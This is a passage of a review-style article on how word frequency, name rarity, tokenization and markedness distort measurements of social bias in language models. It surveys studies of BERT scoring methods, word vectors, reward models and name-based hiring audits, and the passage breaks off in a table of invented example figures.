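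The correction is also unstable. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated the tests with BERT and different versions of the word lists. One test checks whether the model links flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as nearly everybody would expect. Kurita and colleagues had reported an effect size of 0.87 with a simplified list. Husse and Spitz got 0.41 with a similar list and 0.09 with the full one. Rare words caused much of the trouble, because BERT gave some of them probabilities too small for the computer's arithmetic, and the calculation returned no score. The frequency correction therefore worked only after the testers had removed many of the rare words.

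### When the default preference is the bias

The correction treats the model's general preference for "he" as a nuisance, but that preference may be what a tester should worry about. In the invented example, "writer" counts as neutral after the correction, yet a model that chose pronouns with these probabilities would use "he" for three in four writers.

Real models show the same pattern. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, hid the pronoun in sentences about occupations without a strong gender stereotype, such as writer and musician. On average, BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28, while ALBERT gave 0.64 and 0.22. The researchers call both models male-biased based on these results. If the models had a similar preference when the occupation was also hidden, the corrected score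 would be close to zero.

The right measure depends on the question. The corrected score shows whether a model links programming with men more than it links other jobs with men, while the uncorrected probabilities show how often women will appear in its text. Publishing the prior beside the corrected score would let readers answer both questions and see when a neutral result conceals a 3-to-1 preference.

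### Bias scores on shuffled text

In all these cases, part of the apparent frequency effect might reflect a real association. For example, common words may appear in more male contexts. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2022) ruled this out by measuring bias in text that could not contain any associations.

They studied word vectors, an older technology in which a program turns each word into a fixed list of numbers, here 300 of them. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To measure the gender bias of a word such as "battle", researchers calculate its average similarity to eight female words ("she", "woman", "daughter" and so on) and subtract its average similarity to eight male ones. A positive result means the word has a female bias.

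Valentini and colleagues first trained vectors on the English Wikipedia with two widely used methods, GloVe and skip-gram, and scored about 222,000 words. Very common words tended to score as male with both methods, and rare words tended to score as female with GloVe.

They then made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. This kept each word's frequency but removed its associations, so "battle" had no more connection with "he" than any other word did. A sound measure should have shown no bias that varied with frequency. But more common words still leaned more male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words still leaned female with GloVe. The method of measurement must therefore have produced the pattern.

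The likely source is that "he" appears 11.8 million times in the Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. Word vectors record frequency as well as meaning, so a common word can resemble "he" simply because both are common.

Another measure largely avoided the problem. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

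PMI(x, Y) = log [P(x, Y) / (P(x) · P(Y))]

P(x, Y) is the probability that the word x occurs near any word from the list Y, and P(x) and P(Y) are the probabilities of each on its own. Valentini and colleagues subtract the PMI with male words from the PMI with female words. P(x) then cancels out, which leaves

PMI bias = log [P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)]

If "battle" occurs near one in every thousand uses of each pronoun, the Wikipedia frequencies give about 11,800 joint occurrences with "he" and 3,500 with "she". The raw count is more than three times as high for "he", but the two rates are equal, so the PMI bias is zero. Kurita and colleagues' correction similarly divides a word's probability in context by its general probability, but both probabilities come from a model instead of from counts.

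On the shuffled text, the PMI score did not clearly depend on word frequency and leaned slightly male for both common and rare words. But PMI is erratic for rare words, and because it counts only direct co-occurrences, it misses associations that arise through synonyms. Researchers also use PMI to screen test sentences for words associated with one group.

Valentini and colleagues accept that the gap between 11.8 million and 3.5 million is "a type of bias in itself", but they argue that anyone can measure it by counting words and that a score for stereotyped contexts should exclude it.

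In a follow-up experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of one word without changing its associations. They deleted sentences containing "he" at random, which preserved the kinds of contexts it appeared in, until only about 10,000 uses remained. "She" still occurred more than 3 million times. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" then scored as female, more strongly than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to score as male. The researchers found similar shifts with "African" and "European" and with "rich" and "poor". To correct for this, they suggest comparing groups of words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the frequencies match.

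These results apply to substitution tests only by analogy. A word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas BERT and later models compute a new representation of the word from the surrounding text each time. The experiments with vectors also involved no sentence pairs, word substitutions or decisions. They show that frequency alone can produce a convincing pattern of bias in a widely used measure, but they don't measure how much it contributes when a tester changes "he" to "she" in a medical note. The nearest equivalent for language models is Kaneko and Bollegala's test with every word hidden, which also removed the sentences' content and still produced a preference.

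### Testing the scores on models with a known bias

When two formulas disagree about a real model, it is hard to tell which is right. Kaneko and Bollegala compare a sentence claiming that immigrants "are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction" with a copy about Americans. Under the CrowS-Pairs formula, BERT assigned the shared words about eight times as much probability in the sentence about Americans. AULA scored the sentence about immigrants slightly higher. They call AULA's result correct and attribute the other to frequency, since "Americans" occurs about twice as often as "immigrants" in their corpus. But BERT may not have learned this stereotype, in which case the CrowS-Pairs result was correct.

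Several teams have therefore trained models on deliberately biased text and checked which scores detect the bias. Kaneko and colleagues trained 11 versions each of BERT and ALBERT on mixtures that ranged from only sentences with female words to only sentences with male words. They reasoned that a good score should rise with the share of male sentences. AULA followed the mixture best, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.60 depending on the model and the type of text. AUL came next, followed by the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. Kurita and colleagues' corrected score came last, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.25.

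This ranking is less damaging to the corrected score than it looks, because the researchers varied how often male and female words appeared, not how men and women were described. The correction is supposed to remove differences in frequency, so a low correlation is partly to be expected. By the same reasoning, the good results of AUL and AULA suggest that these scores do respond to frequency, although Kaneko and Bollegala had recommended them as less sensitive to it.

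Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, varied the associations instead. They linked 100 occupations at random with genders, religions and ethnic groups, so most cooks might be Hindu in one version of the text and Christian in another. They generated 29,800 sentences for each version and retrained BERT on them. Because the links were random, no group was more common than the others across all occupations.

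The plain probabilities of the group words in a blank, not corrected for the prior, reflected these links fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for gender, 0.65 for religion and 0.67 for ethnicity. Two scores based on vector similarity reached about 0.36 for gender, −0.10 for religion and 0.17 for ethnicity. But the comparison favored the plain probabilities, because the researchers had used them to check whether each model had learned its links and had retrained the models that fell short.

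Zalkikar and Chandra tested only whether a score moves in the right direction. They retrained each of four masked models twice, once on the CrowS-Pairs sentences biased against disadvantaged groups and once on those biased against advantaged groups. They compared each retrained model with its original in all nine categories, for a total of 72 comparisons per score. The CrowS-Pairs score moved in the right direction in 94% of them, AUL in 93% and AULA in 88%. Three other measures, based on how far the correct word falls below the model's best guess, moved in the right direction every time.

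These success rates are high, but the test was easy because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same sentences. The design does avoid much of the frequency problem by comparing two versions of a model on the same pair of sentences, so an advantage that "John" has over "Mary" in both versions largely cancels out. A developer can use this comparison to check whether further training has made a model more biased, but not whether the original model was biased, because a score can change in the right direction even if its starting value is wrong.

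### Frequency in reward models

Evidence from more recent systems comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The score is supposed to reflect an answer's quality, so word frequency should not affect it.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models, most of them among the top twenty on a public leaderboard in January 2025. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with each word's frequency in English.

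More common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". This could be partly because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". So positive meaning accounts for much of the effect for "best", but it cannot explain the effect for "worst", where a positive word is a bad answer. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the language models that developers turn into reward models, because those language models learned to predict common words.

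The experiment scored single words as answers and did not swap demographic terms in longer texts, so it doesn't show how much frequency affects an ordinary substitution test. But it does show a problem with comparing group words directly. Some of the ten models gave very low scores to words for minorities, such as "homosexuals". The researchers think the scores were probably low because these words appeared mainly in answers that human raters had rejected. A tester who compared "homosexuals" with a much more common word would measure the effect of those rejections and the effect of frequency together.

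## First names: separating the group from the rarity of the name

"She" is less common than "he" in typical training text, and a tester who swaps one for the other can't avoid this difference. Each group has many first names, some common and some rare, so a tester who swaps names instead can look for two that suggest different groups but occur about equally often.

Names also suit realistic tests. A job application, for example, includes the applicant's name but seldom states race. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* that names are among the details chatbots most often remember about their users.

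### What else a name suggests

A name can point to a famous person. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives the example "What year was Adam Smith born?" Replacing "Adam" with "Bessie" changes the correct answer from 1723 to 1894. A name can also suggest a social class, or an age, because fashions in names change.

The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment differ in class as well as race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, groups them by the education level of the mothers of children with those names. The highest group contains 11 of the 18 White names and none of the 14 Black names, while the lowest contains two Black names and no White names.

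Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked ten volunteers what 30 names of this kind suggested to them. The volunteers recovered the intended race every time, but they also picked up other signals:

| Volunteers' ratings | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read as lower-status | 0% | 56% | – |
| Read as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Familiarity (higher is more familiar) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
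| Ease of pronunciation (higher is easier) | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |

The panel was small and recruited by the researchers themselves, but its answers suggest that replacing "Greg Walsh" with "Jamal Washington" changes the name's familiarity and the applicant's apparent class as well as race. Morla and colleagues do not attribute any result for the Hispanic names to race, because those names also suggest foreign birth.

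Language models differ in the status they associate with names. When the researchers put similar questions to four models, one classified 93% of the Black names as lower-status and another classified none of them as lower-status. A model that makes this association doesn't necessarily act on it (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026).

### Which names are common

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in the training text of four early language models, or in reconstructions of that text. They labelled each name with the race its bearers most often reported and with its more common gender in birth records. For each group, the table gives the median number of times a name appears in Wikipedia and the share of names that BERT keeps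 as a single token.

| Group | Median count in Wikipedia | Kept as one token by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 33% |
| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

The median White man's name appears 18 times as often as the median Black woman's name. BERT is also more likely to keep a frequent name as a single token (the correlation was 0.84). A tester who picks names by race and gender alone will therefore usually change frequency and token length as well.

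Names that strongly signal race can be much rarer than the typical name of their group. Kaneko and Bollegala counted 491,860 uses of "James" in Wikipedia and a collection of books but only 6,292 of "Jamal", a ratio of 78 to 1.

It is less clear that rarity gives a name worse associations. Wolfe and Caliskan measured how closely each model associated names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Among non-White names in BERT, rarer names had less pleasant associations, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. With a shorter list of words, however, the correlation was −0.02. In the other three models it was between −0.14 and 0.23. Rarity also can't explain every bad association, because common women's names in BERT were more strongly linked with family, as opposed to career, than rare ones were.

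The paper also argued that models "overfit" rare names, meaning they rely too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared during training. That claim has not held up. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports a bug in the code for one of the two measurements behind it. With the bug fixed, that measurement did not correlate significantly with name frequency. The name counts and token shares don't depend on the faulty code.

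Evidence from word vectors also points to frequency. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that negative bias in vectors trained on a region's text predicts racial hostility there, but only through how often the names occur.

### Holding race or token length fixed

An and Rudinger first confirmed the correlations with 5,748 names from US voter files. White names and men's names were again the most likely to be single tokens in BERT. The researchers then asked whether race, gender and token length each affect a model's answers when the other two stay the same.

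The study used 686 first names in 24 groups, one for each combination of four races or ethnicities, two genders and a length of one, two or three BERT tokens. Each group had 30 names, except for the three-token Asian names, of which the study found only 7 for men and 19 for women.

The test used Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one of them, Kai makes a wish and truly believes that it will come true. The model has to choose the best description of Kai, which is "a believing person". The answer should be the same whatever the person is called. The researchers took 50 such questions, had another language model write a large number of new wrong answers, and ended up with about 4.8 million test questions. They analysed the results as follows:

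1. For each name and each word, they calculated a success rate, the share of wrong answers containing the word that fooled the model. With "Nichelle" in the question, 5,457 wrong answers contained "violent", and the model preferred 183 of them to the right answer. The success rate is 183/5,457, or about 3.4%.
2. They did this for 736 words, which gave every name a profile of 736 success rates.
3. To compare two groups of names, they picked three names at random from each group and averaged their profiles.
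4. They assigned every name in the two groups to the closer average and counted how often this gave the right group. If the model treated the groups alike, the guesses would be right about 50% of the time.
5. They shuffled the names between the groups 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would do as well.

With BERT, the guesses were close to 100% right for almost every pair of groups. One-token names of Black women separated perfectly from one-token names of White women, which token length cannot explain. One-token and three-token names of Black women also separated, although race and gender were the same. An exception was one-token Asian names, for which men's and women's profiles were indistinguishable.

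RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed a similar but weaker pattern. An and Rudinger suspect that the models' tokenizers are one reason. For example, BERT keeps "Nancy" as a single token, but the other two models split it into "N" and "ancy". Those models also keep fewer names whole, so some groups were very small. The one-token group for Hispanic women had only eight names.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect by changing the training data. They copied the training questions with new names so that every race, gender and token length appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times larger. BERT still treated the groups differently after training on this set. They conclude that the differences come mostly from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, and that balancing the names later is not enough to remove them.

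A score near 100% means that two groups have consistently different profiles. It doesn't measure how large the differences are or which group they would hurt. With 736 success rates per name, many small differences can together produce a high score. BERT was also weak at this task, answering only 61% of the original questions correctly.

The larger gap in the design is that An and Rudinger did not hold frequency fixed. Token length is only a rough proxy for it, because one single-token name can be many times as common as another. If the one-token names of White women were more common than those of Black women, frequency could account for part of the difference between the two sets of names. Some of the apparent effect of token length may also be due to frequency, since one-token names were more common on average than longer ones. Comparisons between two-token and three-token names are safer,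 because the researchers found similar frequencies for both.

### Matching names on frequency

The obvious improvement is to match the names on frequency as well. Suppose a résumé-screening model gives these average scores, which are invented:

| | Common names | Rare names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 76 |
| Black | 79 | 75 |

A tester who replaces a common White name with a rare Black one sees a drop of 5 points. The table shows that race accounts for 1 point and rarity for 4. Those 4 points may be a confound or a harm in their own right, depending on the tester's question. Only a test with both common and rare names from each group can measure them.

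Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, developed a way to find suitable pairs of names. They wanted to reduce gender bias in training text by swapping men's and women's names, so each name needed a fixed partner. Using US Social Security records, they plotted every name by the number of men and the number of women who had it. An algorithm then paired the 2,500 most common men's names with the 2,500 most common women's names to minimize the total distance between partners.

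The plot accounts for both how common a name is and how strongly it signals gender. If the researchers had matched names only on frequency, "John" might have been paired with "Taylor", a name both men and women have, and the swap would often have left the gender unclear. If they had matched only on the strength of the signal, "James" might have been paired with the rare name "Sybil". A test for racial bias could do the same with the number of people who have each name and the share of them who are Black.

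However, a name's frequency in official records can differ from its frequency in the text a model is trained on. A celebrity can make a name far more common in writing than among voters, and "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words. Counts from the training text are better when it is available, but Wolfe and Caliskan had to rely largely on reconstructions of it even for the early models. Matching names on frequency also does not control for class or age, which require separate ratings or records.

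### Token length at equal frequency

Even equally common names can differ in token length. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of that difference alone, using a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by adding pieces of text in ranked order until they reach a preset size, such as 32,000. The last piece added is very similar to the first one left out, but it becomes a single token while the other stays split. A sudden jump in the model's probabilities at that cut-off must therefore come from tokenization.

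The researchers trained their own models and examined about 5,000 pieces of text around the cut-off. In a model with 57 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the average log-probability was −7.72 for text with its own token and −10.60 for text without one, so having its own token made a piece of text about 17 times as likely. The factor was about 2.7 in a model with 850 million parameters and little different at 340 million. The effect may therefore not vanish in larger models, but the researchers did not test any as large as today's chatbots.

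This matters most for bias scores that include the probability of the name, as the StereoSet formula does when the name is the word that changes. If the factor of 2.7 applied to names, a one-token name would have that advantage over an equally common two-token name before the rest of the sentence had any influence. The result is less relevant to a hiring test, where the name is part of the input and the model produces a decision.

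Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 newer language models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 65% of White men's names were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12% of Black women's names. Part of the gap remained after they adjusted for how common the names were and how many letters they had, with a Black name having 0.42 times the odds of a White name of being a single token. A tester who matches names on frequency therefore also needs to check token length.

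The researchers next built 200 pairs of names matched on race, gender, frequency and number of letters. In each pair, one name was a single token and the other was split into two or three. They put the names into hiring, lending, medical and fellowship cases. Partway through the model's computation, they read off the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" and combined them into a score for how favourably the model was describing the person. For medical cases, the score measured concern instead. Scores differed systematically between one-token and split names in all three of the main models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

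That is the best evidence so far that something linked to token length matters beyond race, gender and official frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization causes the difference, because they could not see how often each name occurred in the training text. "Emily" and a split name with the same official frequency may have appeared there in very different numbers. Their score also describes an intermediate state of the model, and a difference there may not change the model's decision.

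In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models from 2024 choose which of two names better fitted a sentence such as "___ is filling out taxes for 2025". Token length had no visible effect, as the names chosen most often were about average in token length. But all the names came from lists of the 500 most popular for their gender and decade, so the experiment didn't include really rare names.

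The same experiment gives separate estimates for popularity, race and age. Being the more popular name raised the log-odds of being chosen by between 0.03 and 0.58, depending on the model. The corresponding range for White names was −0.06 to 0.19, with two models slightly less likely to choose them. Four of the five models were also more likely to choose names from the 1980s than names from the 2010s. But some sentences mentioned a 45th birthday or saving for retirement, which makes a name from the 1980s the better guess.

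### Name-only audits in hiring

Hiring audits from 2024 and 2025 found large differences between names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that select résumés by comparing numerical representations of documents. These models disadvantaged Black men in up to 100% of the comparisons. How often a name appears in text also affected which résumés they selected, which is direct evidence that rarity can matter in hiring tasks. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

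Newer models produce different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models decide whether to call back applicants for 6,006 real job openings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the first and last names were distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant difference.

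Gao and colleagues took their names from the lists of earlier field experiments and do not report matching them on frequency or class. The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo could therefore reflect race, class, rarity or a mixture. The later reversal is harder to attribute to rarity, because every model was tested on names from the same lists. A penalty for rare names would have worked against the Black names, so it could only have reduced the measured preference for them. Rarity could explain the reversal only if the newer models favored rare names.

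Morla and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction. In the four hiring tests with a significant result, White men's names received the lowest average scores. The gap between the highest and lowest of six groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, since the volunteers had found the White names more familiar than the Black ones. Difficulty of pronunciation was more plausible, because "Geoffrey Schroeder" was the hardest name to pronounce. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the two names with the surname Schroeder, White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four tests, and the effect grew in two. This rough check covers only one surname, and the researchers made no similar check for class. They say that a name-based audit cannot fully separate race from status and familiarity.

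The most recent of these audits found no clear effect of names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked job applicants, borrowers and patients. Either the files differed only in the name, or the researchers balanced the names across files of different quality. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale and were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often. Being listed first in a ranking mattered at least as much as any group difference.

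The study could miss differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran also caution that the result may not hold when dialect, a photograph or an explicit statement signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) supports this caution.

They used 40 names from a database of names that people had rated, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate race from the class that a name suggests. This is less of a problem with a null result, because the comparison includes every difference between the two sets of names. If the models had marked down names for being rare or suggesting a lower class, and the Black names had more of those features, the Black applicants should have scored lower, but any such gap was too small to detect. A preference for Black applicants could still have cancelled out such a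 penalty, and ruling that out would require White names that are equally rare and suggest the same class.

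## Explicit group labels: the effect of naming a group that usually goes unnamed

A first name is only weak evidence of a person's race, and it may also suggest class and age. A tester can make race explicit by stating the group, as in "a Black cartoonist" and "a White cartoonist". But writers state some groups far more often than others, so one of these phrases may be much more common than the other.

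### Marked and unmarked groups

An American newspaper might call the head of a company its "first Black president", but it would usually call a White head just "the president". "White president" is grammatical and clear, but few people write it unless race is the topic. Linguists call a group marked if writers tend to name it, and unmarked if writers leave readers to assume it. In much English text, White people, men and heterosexuals are unmarked.

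Markedness is one form of reporting bias, the tendency to leave out whatever readers would take for granted. *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of breathing and murder. People breathe all the time but seldom write about it, so a model that learns only from text can misjudge how common breathing and murder are.

Suppose a training text mentions 900 White company presidents and 100 Black ones, and the writers state the race of 2% of the White presidents and 30% of the Black ones. The text then contains "White president" 18 times, "Black president" 30 times and plain "president" 952 times. "White president" is the rarest of the three, although 90% of the presidents are White. Plain "president" refers to a White president about 93% of the time.

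Raw word frequency is a separate problem. "White" is a very common word, partly because it is also a colour, but combining it with a noun such as "president" or "cartoonist" is unusual.

### Unnatural pairs in published test sets

Many such combinations appear in the most widely used test sets. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists the problems found in samples of 100 items from several sets, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One CrowS-Pairs item describes a "young gay man", and its partner describes a "young straight man", a phrase few people would write. Another pair replaces "little black Drew" with "little white Drew".

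The crowdworkers who wrote CrowS-Pairs also used unmarked groups as all-purpose replacements. They changed "poor" to "white" 18 times, "Jew" to "white" 12 times and "mentally ill" to "white" 7 times. Such pairs name a group that normally goes unnamed and also compare groups of different kinds.

Blodgett and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid. A useful test often compares a disadvantaged group with a dominant one, and naming both in the same way departs from normal usage. Their criticism comes from reading the sentences rather than running models, so it doesn't show how much the odd wording changes a score.

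### Early results with race labels

The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested race labels in prompts such as "The [RACE] man was very". The researchers generated 800 continuations of each prompt and measured how positive the words in them were. The continuations for "Black" scored lowest in five of seven models. The researchers warned that naming a race in the prompt leads the model to write about race, so the results may not reflect how it describes people when the prompt names no race.

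A year later, DeepMind researchers added the missing comparison with unlabeled prompts. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they tested their Gopher model with 34 templates such as "The [RACE] person could", and also with no label ("The person could"). They generated 100 continuations per prompt and scored their sentiment, leaving out the prompt so that the label could not affect the score directly.

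"White" and "Black" both had notably low scores, while the prompts without a label scored slightly positive. This may be because both labels produced more uses of "racism", "race" and "skin", while the unlabelled prompts produced more general words such as "life", "time" and "car". "White" also produced more uses of "racist" and "privilege" than "Black" did. The researchers concluded that people mostly write "White" when discussing race, and they cautioned against swapping group terms "without careful thought on markedness".

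The labels "Black" and "White" both lowered the score, so a tester who measured only the difference between the two scores would have missed most of the effect.

### Sentences with the label "White"

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 paper with newer models and a second method of classification. The models classified sentences as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers created the sentences by filling three sets of templates with labels for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

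| Test set | Example | Sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of [RACE] heritage." | 3,300 | One third each negative, neutral and positive |
| Regard | "[RACE PHRASE] was a pimp." | 5,555 | Mixed |
| NS-Prompts | "A [RACE] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." | 48,840 | All neutral |

In the first experiment, the researchers trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 11,855 other sentences with known sentiment. They trained each model five times with different random starting points. In the second, they skipped this training and asked six models, including Gemma and Qwen-2.5, for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences.

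Their measure is the false-positive-rate gap. For negative sentiment, the false positive rate (FPR) of a group is the share of its positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly calls negative. The gap for group X is

d(X) = FPR(X) − mean FPR of all six groups

Suppose a model wrongly calls 20% of the White sentences negative, 16% of the African American ones, 12% of the Asian ones and 10% of the sentences for each of the other three groups. The mean is 13%, so the gap is +7 points for White and +3 for African American. The gap for positive sentiment is calculated the same way, from the negative and neutral sentences that the model wrongly calls positive. The model classifies a group less favourably than the average group if the group's gap is above zero for negative sentiment and below zero for positive sentiment.

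On the Amazon set, most of the trained models misclassified White sentences as negative significantly more often than average, and every model misclassified them as positive significantly less often. The larger OPT models, Llama-2 and Mistral also made more negative errors than average on African American and Asian sentences, though by a smaller margin.

The effect was weaker for the job descriptions in NS-Prompts. RoBERTa and Llama-2 again produced similar results for White and African American sentences, with more negative errors and fewer positive ones. For the other models, the negative gap for White was near zero. All models still classified White job descriptions as positive less often than average. On the Regard set, the gaps were somewhat smaller, and the results for White and African American sentences were again similar in many models.

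Kohankhaki and colleagues chart most results for individual groups, but report the distance between the highest and lowest group for each model, averaged over the three sets. The table shows five of the models, with their accuracy on the Amazon set.

| Model | Accuracy | Range between groups, wrongly negative | Range between groups, wrongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-355M | 62% | 19.8 points | 15.4 points |
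| Llama-2-13B | 65% | 20.7 points | 14.3 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 74% | 8.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 3.2 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 2.0 points | 8.9 points |

The White group was at one end of the range 58% of the time for negative errors and 100% of the time for positive errors. With six groups and two ends, it would be there about 33% of the time by chance.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less affected by markedness, because Llama-3 has the smallest ranges. But Llama-3 also made the fewest mistakes, so its error rates had less room to differ between groups. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the size of the ranges, since the smallest OPT model had an accuracy of 69% but a range of only 3.9 points for negative errors.

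When the researchers prompted models for the sentiment without the extra training, White and African American sentences mostly showed the same pattern, though with more noise, so the training is unlikely to have caused it. The confidence intervals in both experiments come from five runs on the same sentences. They show that the result is stable for these templates and labels, but not whether it would hold for others.

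### Is markedness the cause?

Kohankhaki and colleagues argue that the test sentences produce more errors because "White" is rarely attached to a noun in the training text, which makes the sentences unusual for the models, and not because the models are biased against White people. They call this explanation, markedness, a conjecture. They inferred it without counting how often each label occurs in the training text or testing the same sentences without a label.

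Their best evidence for markedness comes from other unmarked groups. When they repeated the prompting experiment with Amazon templates for sexuality and gender, "heterosexual" showed a pattern similar to "White". Male labels did too, though fewer of those gaps were statistically significant. Markedness predicts these results, which an explanation based only on the word "White" would not.

Other results fit less well. African American is a marked group, so markedness doesn't explain why its sentences resemble the White ones. Rare phrasing alone can't cause the errors either, because "a Pacific Islander cartoonist" must also be rare, and the researchers describe no such pattern for Pacific Islanders.

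Because the researchers compare each group with the average of all six, a gap for White could appear even if the word "White" had no effect. If "Hispanic" and "Pacific Islander" made job descriptions sound more positive, the average would rise and White would fall below it. This would be consistent with the NS-Prompts results, where most models classified White sentences as positive less often but not as negative more often.

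At least three other explanations are possible.

**Negative contexts.** Writers may name White people mainly in passages about racism or crime. This explanation also starts from markedness, but it attributes the harm to the words around the label rather than to the label's rarity. Gopher's vocabulary supports it, and so does *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large public collection of training text. The paper reports the average sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The average was negative for every racial group, perhaps because news reports often describe suspects in this way. But "black" had the lowest average, whereas Kohankhaki and colleagues found the clearest pattern for White. The contexts of these phrases therefore can't fully explain Kohankhaki and colleagues' ranking, unless "African American" has better associations than "black".

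Kohankhaki and colleagues appear to have used a single term for White people, since the Amazon set has 300 White sentences, compared with 600 for African Americans and 900 for American Indians. A different term, such as "Caucasian", might have given a different result. "White" is also ambiguous. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examined how a model represents "black" and "white" internally when the context leaves the meaning open. The version with alignment training, which makes models more helpful and less harmful, mostly represented the words as colours. The version without it showed no clear preference for either meaning. Kohankhaki and colleagues used models without later alignment steps, so confusion with the colour is unlikely to have caused their result.

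Some phrases also take on a distinct meaning with a particular group label. "A splendid show of White heritage" sounds like praise for a white nationalist rally, but "a splendid show of Asian heritage" does not. The test counts a negative answer as an error in both cases, though a human reader might well give that answer for the first. Garg and colleagues described this problem of asymmetric pairs, using "white power" as an example. The problem affects the Amazon sentences about heritage and culture more than the job descriptions, where the negative gap for White was near zero in most models.

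The models may really have learned to rate White people lower. Kohankhaki and colleagues reject this, but the errors on White and African American sentences came from the same test. If markedness and odd wording can produce a false sign of bias against White people, a tester can't accept the similar result for African Americans as evidence of bias just because it matches expectations. Some newer hiring audits found a slight preference for Black names, which is independent evidence, but they tested different models on a different task, so they provide little evidence about RoBERTa or Llama-2.

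### Controls that could separate the explanations

The simplest control is the same sentence without a label. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend it for future work, along with a neutral placeholder such as "[RACE]". The invented numbers below show what this control adds, alongside a second control that uses a label unrelated to race.

| Sentence begins | Wrongly called negative |
|---|---|
| A cartoonist is … | 5% |
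| A left-handed cartoonist is … | 10% |
| A Black cartoonist is … | 11% |
| A White cartoonist is … | 11% |

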